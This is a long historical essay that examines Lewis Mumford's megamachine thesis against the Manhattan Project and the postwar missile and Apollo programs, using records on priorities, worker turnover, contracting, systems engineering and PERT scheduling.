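# The Manhattan Project, Space Programs and the Military-Industrial Complex as Modern Megamachines

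## What Lewis Mumford meant by a megamachine

Lewis Mumford (1895–1990) was an American historian and critic who wrote mostly about cities and machines. In the 1960s he coined the word "megamachine" for a large organization in which people serve as specialized, replaceable parts under central command. He argued that the kings of Egypt and Mesopotamia built the first ones about five thousand years ago to raise monuments and fight wars. He believed that megamachines had returned in the twentieth century. His examples included the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War, and the missile and space programs that followed.

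Many people were already worried about such programs by then. President Dwight Eisenhower warned in his 1961 farewell address of a military-industrial complex, meaning the armed services, the arms contractors and their political allies, seen as a group with a shared interest in military spending. Mumford went much further, because he thought an ancient form of rule had come back inside countries that still held elections. It matters whether he described these programs correctly, because they are now models for people who want a state-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds people across all kinds of cognitive work.

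### The pyramid as a machine's product

In his 1966 essay *The First Megamachine*, Mumford argued that the pyramid age invented a way of organizing people. Egypt's builders had the lever and the inclined plane but no wheel, pulley or screw. Yet within about three hundred years they went from the first small pyramid to the Great Pyramid at Giza, whose sides run 755 feet and differ from one another by less than eight inches. Mumford attributed this to the king's power to draft laborers from the farms in quarterly shifts, divide the work into narrow tasks and pass exact orders down to every gang. He estimated the combined power of the workforce at a hundred thousand manpower, or roughly 10,000 horsepower. He thought archaeologists had overlooked the invention because it consisted entirely of people. It was also fragile, and "went dead" when the king's authority failed through death, defeat or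 disbelief.

Mumford meant the word "machine" literally. The nineteenth-century engineer Franz Reuleaux had defined a machine, more or less, as a combination of resistant parts, each with a special function, that works under human control to transmit motion and perform work. Mumford argued that a pyramid gang meets this definition once its members do their set task and nothing else. He describes the laborers as unmoved by any impulse of their own, although he also mentions that they left names such as "Boat Gang" and "Vigorous Gang" on the blocks in red ochre. He thought such men would have felt at home on an assembly line, but they also seem to have had some team pride, which is an impulse of their own. Even in Egypt, then, real crews probably matched the ideal of a literal machine only to some degree, and the same allowance has to apply to the modern cases.

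Two years earlier, *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (Mumford, 1964) had placed this kind of organization in a longer history. "Technics" was Mumford's word for technology together with the skills and habits around it. Democratic technics is small-scale production directed by the craftsman or farmer who does it, and it is weak but durable. Authoritarian technics is large, centrally directed and immensely powerful, but unstable. Mumford thought the two had existed side by side since late Neolithic times, and that authoritarian technics was close to wiping out the democratic kind.

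### The ancient parts and their modern counterparts

Mumford matches the old parts to new ones most explicitly in *The Pentagon of Power* (1970), the second volume of *The Myth of the Machine*. There, the wartime American president takes the place of the king, who gives the original command and brings the parts together.

Mumford was not consistent about this. In the 1964 essay, he had written that the new system has no visible king, that authority lies in the system itself, and that even its managers and scientists are caught in it. In *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. I)*, Mumford (1967) called the modern sovereign state an enlarged, abstract counterpart of the divine king. These accounts are compatible if a president assembled the machine in wartime and it later ran without needing one. The difference matters because a king can order a halt, but it is unclear who could if nobody is in charge.

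Scientists with secret knowledge take the place of the priesthood. Egyptian priests kept the calendar, watched the stars and read omens, and the king could not act safely without them. Mumford thought this knowledge had to stay a monopoly, because outsiders with equal access would see the priests' errors and stop believing they were infallible. He quotes Ipu-wer, who complained after the fall of the Old Kingdom that the secrets of the temple lay bare, and reads this as a complaint about the release of classified information. He saw the Pentagon's game theorists and computers as the new diviners and thought their record was not notably better than that of the men who read entrails.

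Mumford called the bureaucracy the transmission gear of the megamachine. Scribes, stewards and gang bosses carried the king's orders beyond the range of his voice, collected taxes and rounded up labor. Mumford wrote that a bureaucracy in its classic form "originates nothing" and passes orders down without alteration. He added that no bureaucracy could govern a thousand little workshops, each with its own traditions and pride, so this form of control was limited to very large undertakings. That claim is harder to apply to programs that depended on private firms and universities, which had strong traditions and pride of their own.

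The army was the labor gang's counterpart, and Mumford suspected it came first. Its modern equivalent is the conscript force with its arms industry. Mumford wrote that a constant threat of war is the surest way to hold together components that would otherwise be autonomous or nearly so. His critics seem to have overlooked this concession, which implies that the modern components do not obey one will without a continuing threat.

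Mumford listed modern equivalents of the pyramids, including space rockets, reactors, nuclear weapons, superhighways and underground shelters, which he labeled tombs. The comparison is partly religious, because the monument makes the ruler's claims look true, and partly economic. The economist John Maynard Keynes had used pyramid-building as an image for work that employs spare labor, and Mumford called rocket-building its modern counterpart. He also thought the monuments impoverished everyone but the rulers. The archaeologist Henri Frankfort had noted that provincial graves in Middle Egypt held the fewest and poorest goods during the period of the great pyramids, and Mumford expected future historians to write the same about the states then sending men into space.

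### Rewards in place of the whip, and machines in place of people

Mumford thought the modern megamachine differed from the ancient one, in part because rewards had largely replaced the whip. He called this arrangement a "magnificent bribe". Each member of the community may claim food, housing, transport, medical care, entertainment and education in quantities that few people had ever enjoyed. In return, the member must ask for nothing that the system does not provide and take everything it does provide, in the amounts that suit the system. Mumford called many of these goods admirable but objected to the conditions attached to them.

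The contrast with Egypt is one of degree, since Mumford held that force alone had never been enough and that the pharaoh's subjects had to believe in him. The contrast also fits the United States better than the Soviet Union. Mumford described Stalin's Soviet Union as a throwback that relied on terror, enslaved its workers, and for a long time could not produce enough technicians and scientists. The historian Kate Brown later found something close to the bribe in the plutonium towns of both countries.

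The condition attached to the bribe makes Mumford's claim testable. Without it, both forced labor and good wages would be evidence of a megamachine, so nothing about how people came to work there could count against the claim. A worker who can quit, complain in public or bargain for something the employer never offered is not living under the terms Mumford described.

The other difference is automation. The weak point of every ancient megamachine was that it depended on people, who could disobey or, as Mumford put it, harbor purposes that did not coincide with the system's. Automatic control removes those people. A guided missile, for example, carries no crew who might refuse an order. This is probably the most original step in Mumford's account, but he gives it little support. The essay asserts that the weakness has been overcome without naming a program in which machines had replaced people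 who refused. Two years later Mumford remarked that automated factories conceal the human components still essential to them, which counts against this claim.

Mumford's one example from the space program is John Glenn's 1962 orbital flight, when the capsule's automatic controls malfunctioned and Glenn flew it home himself. In Mumford's account, Glenn emerged with the words "Now let man take over!", which Mumford treats as the first protest from inside the system. The example also counts against his argument, because a showpiece of authoritarian technics had kept a man aboard who could override it, and the flight had depended on him.

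### The programs in outline

The Manhattan Project began as a small research effort in 1939. It grew to more than 130,000 people and cost nearly $2 billion, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Manhattan Project*. A civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, then took over the work. The Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project* gives the official history from prewar physics to that agency's founding. The Soviet Union started its own bomb project in the middle of the war. Both countries then built rockets to deliver their bombs, and those rockets also made spaceflight possible.

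| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1942–43 | The Army takes charge of the bomb project under General Leslie Groves | Igor Kurchatov starts a nuclear laboratory in Moscow |
| 1945 | First test on July 16; bombs destroy Hiroshima on August 6 and Nagasaki on August 9 | Stalin puts Lavrenty Beria, his secret-police chief, over a crash program |
| 1947–49 | The Atomic Energy Commission replaces the Army | First atomic test, August 1949 |
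| 1952–53 | First hydrogen device, November 1952 | First thermonuclear test, August 1953 |
| 1954 | The Air Force speeds up Atlas, an intercontinental ballistic missile | The government approves the R-7, a missile of the same class |
| 1957–58 | Congress creates the space agency NASA | The R-7 flies, then launches Sputnik, the first satellite |
| 1959–62 | Atlas, the submarine-launched Polaris and the solid-fueled Minuteman enter service | Yuri Gagarin orbits the Earth, April 1961 |
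| 1961 | President Kennedy asks Congress for a Moon landing within the decade, the goal of the Apollo program | |
| 1969–72 | Apollo 11 lands in July 1969; the last crew returns in December 1972 | The N1 Moon rocket fails on all four launches |

According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the wartime project ended in 1947 when the Commission took over its powers, but the Army district that had run it existed on paper until August 15 of that year. Mumford published *The Pentagon of Power* in 1970, while Apollo crews were still flying, so the book doesn't explain why the landings stopped.

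### What the first critics objected to

Reviewers tended to admire Mumford but distrust his argument. In *Mumford's Provocative Ideas on the Nature of Man*, the historian Carroll Quigley (1967) found an outstanding idea in the first volume but considered the book "a deeply flawed achievement". Marris, in *The City*, complained that analogies of doom fed Mumford's rage indiscriminately, but thought the underlying analysis of power and the form of cities deserved serious attention.

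Another problem with the analogy is that its fit depends on how strictly one reads it. A loose reading fits nearly any large organization, including a railway, which has a chief, experts, clerks and something impressive to show for its money. An American program that depended on Congress for money every year looks like a poor match for the strict reading, which requires a ruler whose word is law and workers without a will of their own. Mumford himself ruled out the loose reading by insisting that the megamachine is no mere administrative organization but a machine in the orthodox technical sense. In the 1964 essay, he also defended his argument as a warning and not a prediction. That defense helps with what he says about the future, but not with his claim that the bomb and rocket programs already had the form of the pharaoh's machine, which can only be checked piece by piece.

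*Is Science Evil?*, a long review by a historian in The New York Review of Books in November 1970, accepted much of Mumford's criticism but disagreed about who was to blame. It argued that Mumford attributes the crisis mainly to the narrowness of the natural sciences and the arrogance of scientists, when the size and use of technology are social and political decisions. It compared blaming scientists to blaming individual farmers for deepening a slump by selling into a glutted market. If the most conscientious scientists all resigned, it argued, duller and less critical ones would replace them and the system would carry on. The review also complained that Mumford offers no way out except a change of mind. *Are physicists to blame?* in Physics Today interpreted Mumford's argument in much the same way, calling it the most sophisticated case yet for blaming science for the damage technology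 was doing to the environment.

Mumford's texts answer the reviewer's charge only in part. In 1964 he wrote that the danger comes from no particular discovery or invention, and that the compulsions behind authoritarian technics are older than the wheel. If so, physicists can hardly be to blame for an organization that existed before modern physics. In the same paragraph, however, he blames a system that has shut out the human personality since Francis Bacon and Galileo defined the aims of technics, which is very nearly what the reviewer accused him of saying. The first explanation, in which the organization came first and used science for its own ends, is more promising for the bomb and the rockets, and it is the one that historical evidence can bear on.

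Mumford's idea of a scientific priesthood also drew criticism. He had faulted the physicists who opposed the bombing of Hiroshima for not going as far as a general strike. A Washington Post column of November 28, 1970, *Even Scientists Can't Halt Power Shovels*, replied that scientists could not have given up a political power they never had. Its example was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. In 1954, after he had shown little enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb, the government held hearings on his loyalty and revoked his security clearance. The column's objection seems right, but it weakens the word "priesthood" more than the theory. If the state can cut its most famous scientist off from the secrets, then the monopoly on that knowledge belongs to the state, and scientists have access only as long as the state allows it.

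Mumford was also careless with numbers. He claimed that twenty years of the atomic energy program had cost $35 billion, more than all American military spending in the Second World War. The usual estimate for the war is around $300 billion in the dollars of the time, over eight times his atomic total, and correcting for inflation would widen the gap. He might have caught the error himself, since he goes on to put the Cold War at more than $50 billion a year. On those figures, the Second World War would have cost the United States less than nine months of the Cold War. The $35 billion does show that the atomic program grew. It averages about $1.75 billion a year, so that, before adjusting for inflation, the country was spending nearly as much each year in peacetime as it had on the entire wartime project. The total doesn't show whether the program grew for its own sake or because the Soviet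 Union had tested a bomb in 1949.

### Five tests

Mumford presented the megamachine as a single thing, but a program could fit his description in some respects and not in others. His account combines five claims that historians can check separately.

1. Central command. One authority sets the goal, and its orders reach the bottom unaltered. Agencies, firms or legislators that could rewrite or block those orders along the way count against him.
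2. Mass mobilization. The program gathers labor and materials on a scale that smaller groups could not reach, and other parts of society go short as a result. Size alone would satisfy only half of this.
3. Monopoly of knowledge. A few people at the top know what the work is for, and secrecy protects their mistakes from criticism. The test fails to the extent that outsiders, or the workers themselves, could find out enough to object.
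4. Compulsion or reward. People stay because leaving brings punishment, or because the rewards come on condition that they ask for nothing else. An ordinary wage, with the freedom to quit and to complain, does not qualify.
5. Self-expansion. The program keeps growing after its stated purpose has gone, because growth serves the people and institutions inside it. One that reaches its goal and then shrinks is evidence against Mumford, and so is one that outsiders manage to stop.

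## How the Manhattan Project raised money, labor and factories

The Manhattan Project began with a letter from two physicists rather than a command, though it looks like Mumford's strongest case, with a wartime president at the top, a general in charge and a workforce that mostly did not know what it was making. In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt, urging the government to look into military uses of uranium fission, and a small Uranium Committee followed. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, describes the first few years as not terribly productive. Officials scaled the work up only after seeing encouraging calculations from Britain, and then turned it over to the Army Corps of Engineers.

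### What the president's orders had to pass through

In June 1942 Roosevelt approved a report on the uranium work that the vice president, the secretary of war and the Army's chief of staff had already endorsed. In August the Army opened an office, the Manhattan District, to run the work, and in September it put General Groves in command.

Groves needed materials first. American factories had more war orders than they could fill, so federal boards gave each program a rating, and manufacturers had to schedule their orders by it. In its history of the priorities program, the Manhattan District (1947) called the bomb the number one job in the country and wrote that Roosevelt had personally ordered top priority for it. Yet the project's general rating in July 1942 was only AA-3, the same as other war construction, because a higher one would have attracted attention. On September 26, the project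 received the power to put the emergency rating AAA on individual orders that would otherwise have stalled. The general rating reached AA-1 only in July 1944, after construction had peaked. In January 1944 the under secretary of war was still reminding the head of the War Production Board that the president had ordered top priority in December 1942.

The project also had to wait for priority in hiring. Early in 1943 the War Manpower Commission, which controlled wartime hiring, would not tell local employment offices to favor the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, over nearby war plants. A Hanford worker quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *Hanford Construction Camp* recalled that the manpower authorities dictated where the project could recruit, and a recruiter interviewed by the museum remembered avoiding the Pacific coast at first because of the aircraft industry. The Commission formally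 gave the Manhattan District number one priority on June 21, 1944, the month employment peaked.

This was still very strong central command by peacetime standards. But other agencies also had a war to supply, and at least until 1944 they weighed presidential orders against competing demands. In Mumford's account, by contrast, the bureaucracy passes orders down unchanged.

The District also relied on private firms for most of the work. DuPont built and ran Hanford, while Tennessee Eastman and Carbide and Carbon Chemicals ran the two largest uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Universities did much of the research. Most of the big contracts were "cost-plus-fixed-fee", meaning that the government repaid a firm's costs and added a set fee. Without such terms, a firm would probably not have agreed to build a plant that nobody had yet designed.

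According to the personnel volume of the Manhattan District's history, the District let contractors keep their customary employment policies within federal limits. In August 1943 DuPont cut Hanford's construction week from 58 hours to 48, against Groves's advice. Turnover among steamfitters and electricians rose sharply, apparently because they wanted the overtime pay. Groves responded in September by overruling the company and ordering a 54-hour week, and turnover fell.

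### Building several answers at once

Nobody in 1942 knew how to make enough bomb material. Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically the same and only slightly heavier. One solution was to separate the two by weight. The other was to put uranium in a reactor, then called a pile, which turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists can extract it.

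The June 1942 report told Roosevelt that any one of four methods might work. It recommended giving the highest priority to whichever plant or plants looked most promising and took the least from other urgent programs. The others would get a rating once planners had compared their needs with those of the rest of the war effort. The Army's official history, from the Office of the Chief of Military History (1985), covers four production processes:

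- The electromagnetic process bends the paths of charged uranium atoms with magnets, and the lighter atoms bend more.
- Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster.
- Liquid thermal diffusion uses a temperature difference to separate them. The Army added it late, after abandoning an earlier candidate, the centrifuge.
- The pile process makes plutonium.

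The case for building in parallel is partly arithmetic. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four methods had an independent 50% chance of working in time. Building all four at once would raise the chance of a bomb from 50% to 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%. Trying them one after another would give the same odds but could take up to four times as long, and the scientists feared that Germany was ahead. The independence assumption is too generous, since the plants competed for the same steel and electricians. Even so, if delay is the worst outcome, it can make sense to pay for plants that may prove useless.

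DuPont also shortened the schedule by starting construction at Hanford before the design was finished. According to the Manhattan District's construction history, engineers chose sites for six piles and four plutonium-separation plants with only limited information about what the structures would look like. They cut the plan to three of each as the design progressed. Buyers ordered materials from rough estimates and kept revising their lists.

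Both routes eventually worked. Oak Ridge supplied the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and Hanford supplied the plutonium for the test device and the Nagasaki bomb. The project differed from pyramid building as Mumford described it, because the people at the top could demand a bomb but could not specify how to make one. They had to wait for laboratories and engineering firms to tell them which orders made sense.

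### The bill

In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who oversaw wartime research for Roosevelt, guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million, which he called "a serious figure". The final cost was about $2 billion. The early money came from funds Roosevelt could spend at his discretion, so officials did not have to tell any appropriations committee about the overrun.

A reader's comment on Wellerstein (2013), *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, lists monthly spending figures from Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history, *The New World*. The District spent $2 million in January 1943, $68 million that November and $111 million in August 1944, its most expensive month. Added together, the monthly figures passed Bush's $400 million in January 1944, a year and a half before the first test. The total reached about $1.75 billion by the end of August 1945 and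 $2.19 billion by the end of 1946. The District spent 43% of that last amount in 1944.

Oak Ridge and Hanford received about 80% of the money, while Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, received 4%. Wellerstein concludes that the project was more a collaboration between the military, the civilian government, industry and universities than a scientific endeavor, and that most of the effort went into engineering and construction.

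Mumford is half right about mass mobilization. No private group could have paid for the project, but it cost a little under 1% of what the United States spent on the war, and at its peak it employed roughly 0.2% of the labor force. Other employers did run short of workers, but mostly in particular trades. When Hanford and Oak Ridge needed 2,500 more electricians in mid-1944, the under secretary of war, the president of the electricians' union and Groves arranged to borrow them from their employers for ninety days at a time. The Army also released about 200 plumbers and pipe fitters from its ranks to work at Hanford for civilian pay.

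### Half a million people for 125,000 jobs

Contractors' employment peaked in June 1944 at 125,310 people, including 84,547 in construction. Higher totals, such as the often-quoted 130,000, may include soldiers. These figures count only the people employed at one time, and turnover was high. From a chart in the personnel history, Wellerstein estimated about 610,000 hires and more than 560,000 departures by the end of 1946.

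The District's historians broke down the reasons for quitting in three samples, each covering three months. The reasons are percentages of resignations.

| | Hanford construction, April–June 1944 | Oak Ridge construction, February–April 1944 | Tennessee Eastman plant, January–March 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly turnover | 20% | 17% | 6.6% |
| Resignations per dismissal | 3 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Own illness | 26% | 22% | 20% |
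| Moving elsewhere | 19% | 25% | 31% |
| Another job | 14% | 10% | 8% |
| Working conditions | 13% | 14% | 21% |
| Illness in family | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| Living conditions | 7% | 12% | 7% |
| Military service | 6% | 6% | 4% |
| Wages | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| School | – | – | 2% |

Dismissals were mostly for absenteeism. Among men at the Tennessee Eastman plant, though, 21% of them were for security reasons.

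At such turnover rates, a project that peaked at 125,000 workers could make half a million hires. If a payroll stayed at 100,000 for two years while 17% of the workers left every month, the employer would have to hire 17,000 replacements a month, or 408,000 over the two years. Adding the original 100,000 gives 508,000 hires. Wellerstein did the calculation with the real monthly totals and got about 485,000 hires up to August 1945, which he rounded to half a million. The National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* also gives a figure of more than 500,000.

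This estimate is slightly circular. Wellerstein used 17% for the whole project because it came closest to reproducing the known total of hires, so the match with that total doesn't independently confirm the estimate. Using one figure also ignores the difference between construction sites and operating plants. Some workers probably appear twice in the total because it counts hires, and Hanford and Oak Ridge had exit-interview offices that tried to persuade departing workers to return or take another job on the site. The number of individuals may well be under half a million.

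But the records support only part of Mumford's picture. The workers were replaceable, since Hanford could lose about a fifth of its builders every month and still get built. They also made their own decisions, leaving because a relative was sick or another job had come up. About half of those who left Hanford had been there four weeks or less. The District had to respond with bowling alleys, nursery schools for working mothers and late shopping hours. DuPont's recruiters interviewed 262,040 people in 47 states to hire 94,307. From late 1943, the company refunded a recruit's train fare after four months of good attendance and paid the fare home after three more.

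In the Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight* on recruitment, former workers say they came out of patriotism, scientific curiosity and fear of a German bomb, but also for the money. Kattie Strickland, a Black janitor at Oak Ridge, remembered earning more money than she had ever seen, though segregation rules barred her from living with her husband.

### What wartime controls did limit

A worker who quit while the employer still needed him could be refused a "certificate of availability", and without one he could not take another job for sixty days. The Manhattan District's historians wrote that this "technically" prevented new employment, but the turnover rates suggest that the rule was less effective in practice. It may also have distorted the table above, since workers who wanted a certificate had good reason to cite illness rather than pay.

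The draft was a stronger threat, but to fewer people. A man's deferment depended on his job, so he could be drafted if he left. But recruiters looked for men the Army was unlikely to take. In March 1944, 51% of DuPont's men at Hanford were 38 or older, and most of the youngest had already failed to qualify for military service.

Other controls restricted what workers could ask for. Federal rules held wages near their 1942 levels, so contractors could not freely outbid one another. Construction unions, which supplied most of the skilled craftsmen, stayed powerful. Their disputes stopped construction 51 times by the end of 1946, but the stoppages took up only about a tenth of one percent of working time. Inside the operating plants, the Army held back union organizing because the public hearings required to recognize a union would have revealed secret information. In December 1944, two unions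 agreed at a White House meeting to postpone their hearings on the condition that they could represent their members in grievances. Three months later, the District's commander decided that Carbide did not have to deal with the unions. A walkout in June 1945 ended with the company firing fifteen people.

The plant operators therefore fit Mumford's idea of the bribe better than the construction crews do. The operators earned good wages and could quit, but they had little chance to bargain for anything their employer had not offered.

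The scientists were in a better position. Many demanded higher salaries than the District thought justified, and the District paid because the project could not succeed without them. Younger technical men often had no such leverage. From May 1943 the Army could draft them and return them to the same work as soldiers in its Special Engineer Detachment. By August 1945 the District had selected more than 3,500 scientific and technical men for military service on the project. Unlike the carpenters, these men could not resign. Mumford's description probably fits them best, although they were among the hardest people to replace. When men transferred out, the Army barred those with technical secrets from any theater where the enemy might capture them, and it tracked every man's address until his death or discharge.

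## How the missile and space programs were coordinated

In February 1954 a committee of scientists advising the Air Force recommended a "Manhattan-like" organization to build an intercontinental ballistic missile. General Bernard Schriever took command of the new missile office in California that August, and one of his first jobs was to assess the Manhattan Project as a model. *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation*, by the historian Stephen Johnson (2002), describes how he found it of limited use. A missile combined more kinds of technology than a bomb did, and many of them were immature. The engines, guidance, airframe and warhead came from different organizations, but they had to fit into one vehicle and work together with no crew aboard to fix anything.

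### A company to check the other companies

The Air Force usually hired a prime contractor, which designed a weapon and chose its own subcontractors. For the Atlas missile, the obvious choice was Convair, an aircraft company that had worked on the design since 1946 and had spent its own money on it after the Air Force canceled the program in 1948. But Schriever thought Convair was holding on to guidance and electronics work it had little experience with, so he gave separate contracts to several "associate" contractors and hired a new company, Ramo-Wooldridge, as systems engineer.

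Systems engineering is the work of designing and checking a product as a whole while different groups build its parts. Under a 1956 agreement with the Air Force, Ramo-Wooldridge had to solve problems in how subsystems fit together, check designs against the Air Force's requirements, set milestones, and monitor the contractors' progress toward them.

The nose cone was an early success for this arrangement. Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers found that a blunt nose would weigh about 3,500 pounds, half as much as Convair's design. A lighter payload needs a smaller rocket and less fuel, so the planned missile shrank from 460,000 pounds to 240,000 and from five engines to three. A company responsible only for the engines would have had little reason to look for ways to reduce the nose cone's weight. Atlas still received less systems engineering than the later Titan and Minuteman missiles, according to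 Air & Space Forces Magazine, because it used engines that earlier programs had nearly finished.

Convair fought the arrangement by lobbying the Pentagon through the aircraft industry's trade association and, with other contractors, leaving Ramo-Wooldridge off the distribution list for required documents. Schriever complained that his office was no match for the pressure industry could apply. In February 1955 the Air Force barred Ramo-Wooldridge from making hardware, which eased the fear that it would use inside information to compete for production work. Convair kept the contract for the airframe and missile assembly. Air Force/Space Digest (1964) adds that Ramo-Wooldridge gave technical advice on choosing contractors but had no say in the final decision. Johnson finds the evidence contradictory but leans toward the same conclusion.

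Schriever's plans also needed 38 approvals or concurrences from the Air Force and the Defense Department. He and Trevor Gardner, an assistant secretary of the Air Force, set up a committee to recommend changes, and Schriever later admitted that they had "loaded" it with people who would come up with the right answers. From November 1955 he could submit one annual plan to one committee under the secretary of defense. The average wait for a contract to build industrial facilities fell from 251 days to 43 by 1958. The new procedure gave him something close to Mumford's central command within the government, but getting it took more than a year of lobbying and the president's support.

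Convair's missile organization then grew from about 300 people in 1954 to 9,000 in 1958 and 32,500 in 1962, by which time it also had other projects.

### Concurrency and what it cost

In an ordinary aircraft program, engineers designed a prototype, tested it, and only then prepared for mass production. The Air Force trained crews and arranged maintenance after that. Schriever overlapped these steps, an approach he called "concurrency". Factories tooled up and builders prepared launch sites while engineers were still testing the design. DuPont had done much the same when it started building Hanford before the design was finished, and Johnson thinks Schriever mainly needed a word that would explain a wartime practice to a peacetime Congress. Gardner explained the approach more bluntly: "We have to buy time with money." They also developed the two-stage Titan as a backup.

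Some of the money went to redoing work. If a test revealed a bad component, engineers might have to change missiles already on the assembly line, the tools that made them, the ground equipment and the training manuals. The Air Force also rebuilt some of its missile bases.

Only three of the first eight Atlas tests succeeded. In the later D series, the first in the operational configuration, 68% did. Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts that after the fifth Atlas in a row exploded, six months before the missile was due to enter service, the secretary of defense called in Schriever and the contractors to discuss "our" problem. The Air Force told Congress that reliability was near 80%, while one of Schriever's own deputies put it at 56% in April 1960. The Strategic Air Command, which would have to fire the missiles, had a reason to be harsh because it also wanted more bombers. It said that it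 had had "zero probability" of launching an Atlas and hitting a target since receiving the first ones a year earlier.

Johnson attributes only two of thirteen failures in the D series to design flaws, and the rest to engine problems (two), random part failures (five) and mistakes by personnel (four). Engineers also found that some missiles on the launch pad did not match their drawings, because people had made hurried repairs without recording them.

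The remedy was configuration control, which the program took largely from Boeing. Anyone who wanted to change a part had to apply to a board with members from every group the change might affect, and the paperwork linked each approved drawing to the actual hardware. If a power engineer wanted to raise a supply from five volts to seven, for example, the board made sure that everyone whose equipment used that supply knew before the change was made. Colonel Samuel Phillips, who managed Minuteman, also had engineers estimate the cost and delay of each change, which made the procedure a way to control the budget as well.

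Minuteman was completed on schedule and on budget. It also burned solid fuel, which eliminated the pumps and leaks that had caused many earlier failures, so it is hard to say how much the paperwork helped. The liquid-fueled Atlas, Titan and Thor missiles are a better test of its effect. All three exceeded 90% reliability as satellite launchers from the mid-1960s, though by then their crews had also had years of practice.

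### PERT and the arithmetic of delay

The Navy had a similar problem with Polaris, a missile that submarines could launch underwater. *How PERT Transformed Project Management*, by the consulting firm Booz Allen, mentions an estimated quarter of a million components to track. The Navy's solution was the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), which a team from its Special Projects Office, Booz Allen and Lockheed developed in 1958, according to an IBM manual, *PERT A Dynamic Project Planning and Control Method*. Because Booz Allen helped create PERT, its praise for the results needs some discounting.

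Planners using PERT draw a project as a network of tasks, with links showing which tasks must finish before others can start. For each task, they ask the people doing it for an optimistic time *a*, a most likely time *m* and a pessimistic time *b*. They then calculate:

- expected time = (a + 4m + b)/6
- standard deviation, a measure of how far the real time may stray from the expected one = (b − a)/6

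A task that could take 2 weeks, will most likely take 4, and might take 12 has an expected time of (2 + 4×4 + 12)/6 = 5 weeks and a standard deviation of (12 − 2)/6, or about 1.7 weeks. The expected time is a week longer than the most likely time because the task could finish 8 weeks later than that but only 2 weeks earlier.

The planners add up the expected times along each route through the network. The longest route is the critical path, and a delay anywhere on it delays the whole project. If three tasks like the one above follow each other, the route is expected to take 15 weeks. If the tasks are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add, so the standard deviation for the route is only about 2.9 weeks, because one task's early finish can make up for another's delay.

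However, an early finish on one route cannot make up for a delay on another where the two meet. Suppose that engineers cannot assemble a missile until the engine, guidance system and airframe have all arrived, and that each has an independent 50% chance of being on time. The chance that all three are on time is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. For a 50% chance of starting assembly on schedule, each part would need about a 79% chance of being on time.

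A planner who looks only at the critical path can overestimate the odds of finishing on time. If three routes are equally long and each has an even chance of finishing on time, the chance that all three do is only one in eight, assuming their delays are independent. Real delays are often related, since a strike or a steel shortage can hold up everything at once, so the three would be on time together more often than that. But a large program has so many points where separate parts must come together that some slippage is to be expected even when every contractor gives honest estimates.

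Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers wanted 90% of test flights to succeed, so each major subsystem could fail only 2% or 3% of the time. For example, if four independent subsystems each work 97.5% of the time, all four will work on about 90% of flights.

### Who used the charts

The scheduling method PERT became famous almost immediately. When the Navy launched the first Polaris missile in 1960, the press covered PERT nearly as much as the launch. By 1964 there were close to a thousand books and articles about it.

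In *The Polaris System Development*, the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky (1972) tried to find out who had used the program's management system. According to his interviews, quoted in Laufer and Russell (2014), none of the contractors' executives had used the data from the original system, and many of them thought the Navy's technical officers had. The technical officers denied it and suggested the program evaluators. The evaluators suggested the Navy's representatives at the plants, who thought someone else must have used it.

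In a separate chapter, Sapolsky concludes that PERT had nothing directly to do with the technical success of Polaris. He argues that its reputation was still extremely valuable because it made the office look too well run for outsiders to interfere with. Technical managers stopped resisting PERT once they realized that Admiral William Raborn, who ran the program, wanted "the facade, not the substance of adoption".

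People who worked with PERT have partly defended it. In *Some Reflections on PERT and Project Management* (Enright, Hamilton and Lehrer, 1990), Charles Enright, a former planner at the missile maker Martin, says that PERT forced people to think through how tasks depended on each other. Robert Hamilton found it most valuable for planning and less so for control. This is compatible with Sapolsky's interviews, since an engineer could learn from drawing the network and then ignore the computer's reports. *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution* (Engwall, 2012) broadly supports Sapolsky but accepts that planning techniques can help groups coordinate, win trust and make the future seem predictable.

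Hamilton's own memories support much of Sapolsky's case, though. When he visited the Polaris office, someone told him that the hands-on managers already knew their schedules and problems, and that PERT was exceptionally valuable for presenting the program to Congress. PERT probably helped some people plan Polaris but did little to help run it.

Mumford would probably have enjoyed this story, since he had compared the Pentagon's computers to the reading of entrails. Raborn's office used an impressive technical display to discourage questions. Unlike a pharaoh, the office needed such a display, because Congress and the Navy's comptrollers could have cut its money or interfered with its work.

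### Apollo brings the methods together

Apollo was larger still. Its workforce is usually estimated at about 400,000 people at the peak in the mid-1960s, roughly three times the Manhattan Project's peak, and most of them worked for contractors. American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept* counts more than 500 contractors. A different company built each of the three stages of the Saturn V Moon rocket, and IBM supplied the rocket's instruments. NASA's procurement actions rose from about 44,000 in 1960 to almost 300,000 in 1965.

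Apollo was late and over budget almost from the beginning, according to Landis's *50 years after the Eagle landed*, and NASA asked the Air Force for Phillips. He set up a central program office with authority over design, purchasing, testing and manufacturing. According to GlobalSpec's *Engineering and Technology Management Tools and Applications*, NASA issued a configuration manual for Apollo in 1964, two years after the Air Force issued its own. President Kennedy had fixed the deadline and the crews' safety required reliable hardware, so managers had little choice but to let costs rise, and the total came to $25.4 billion.

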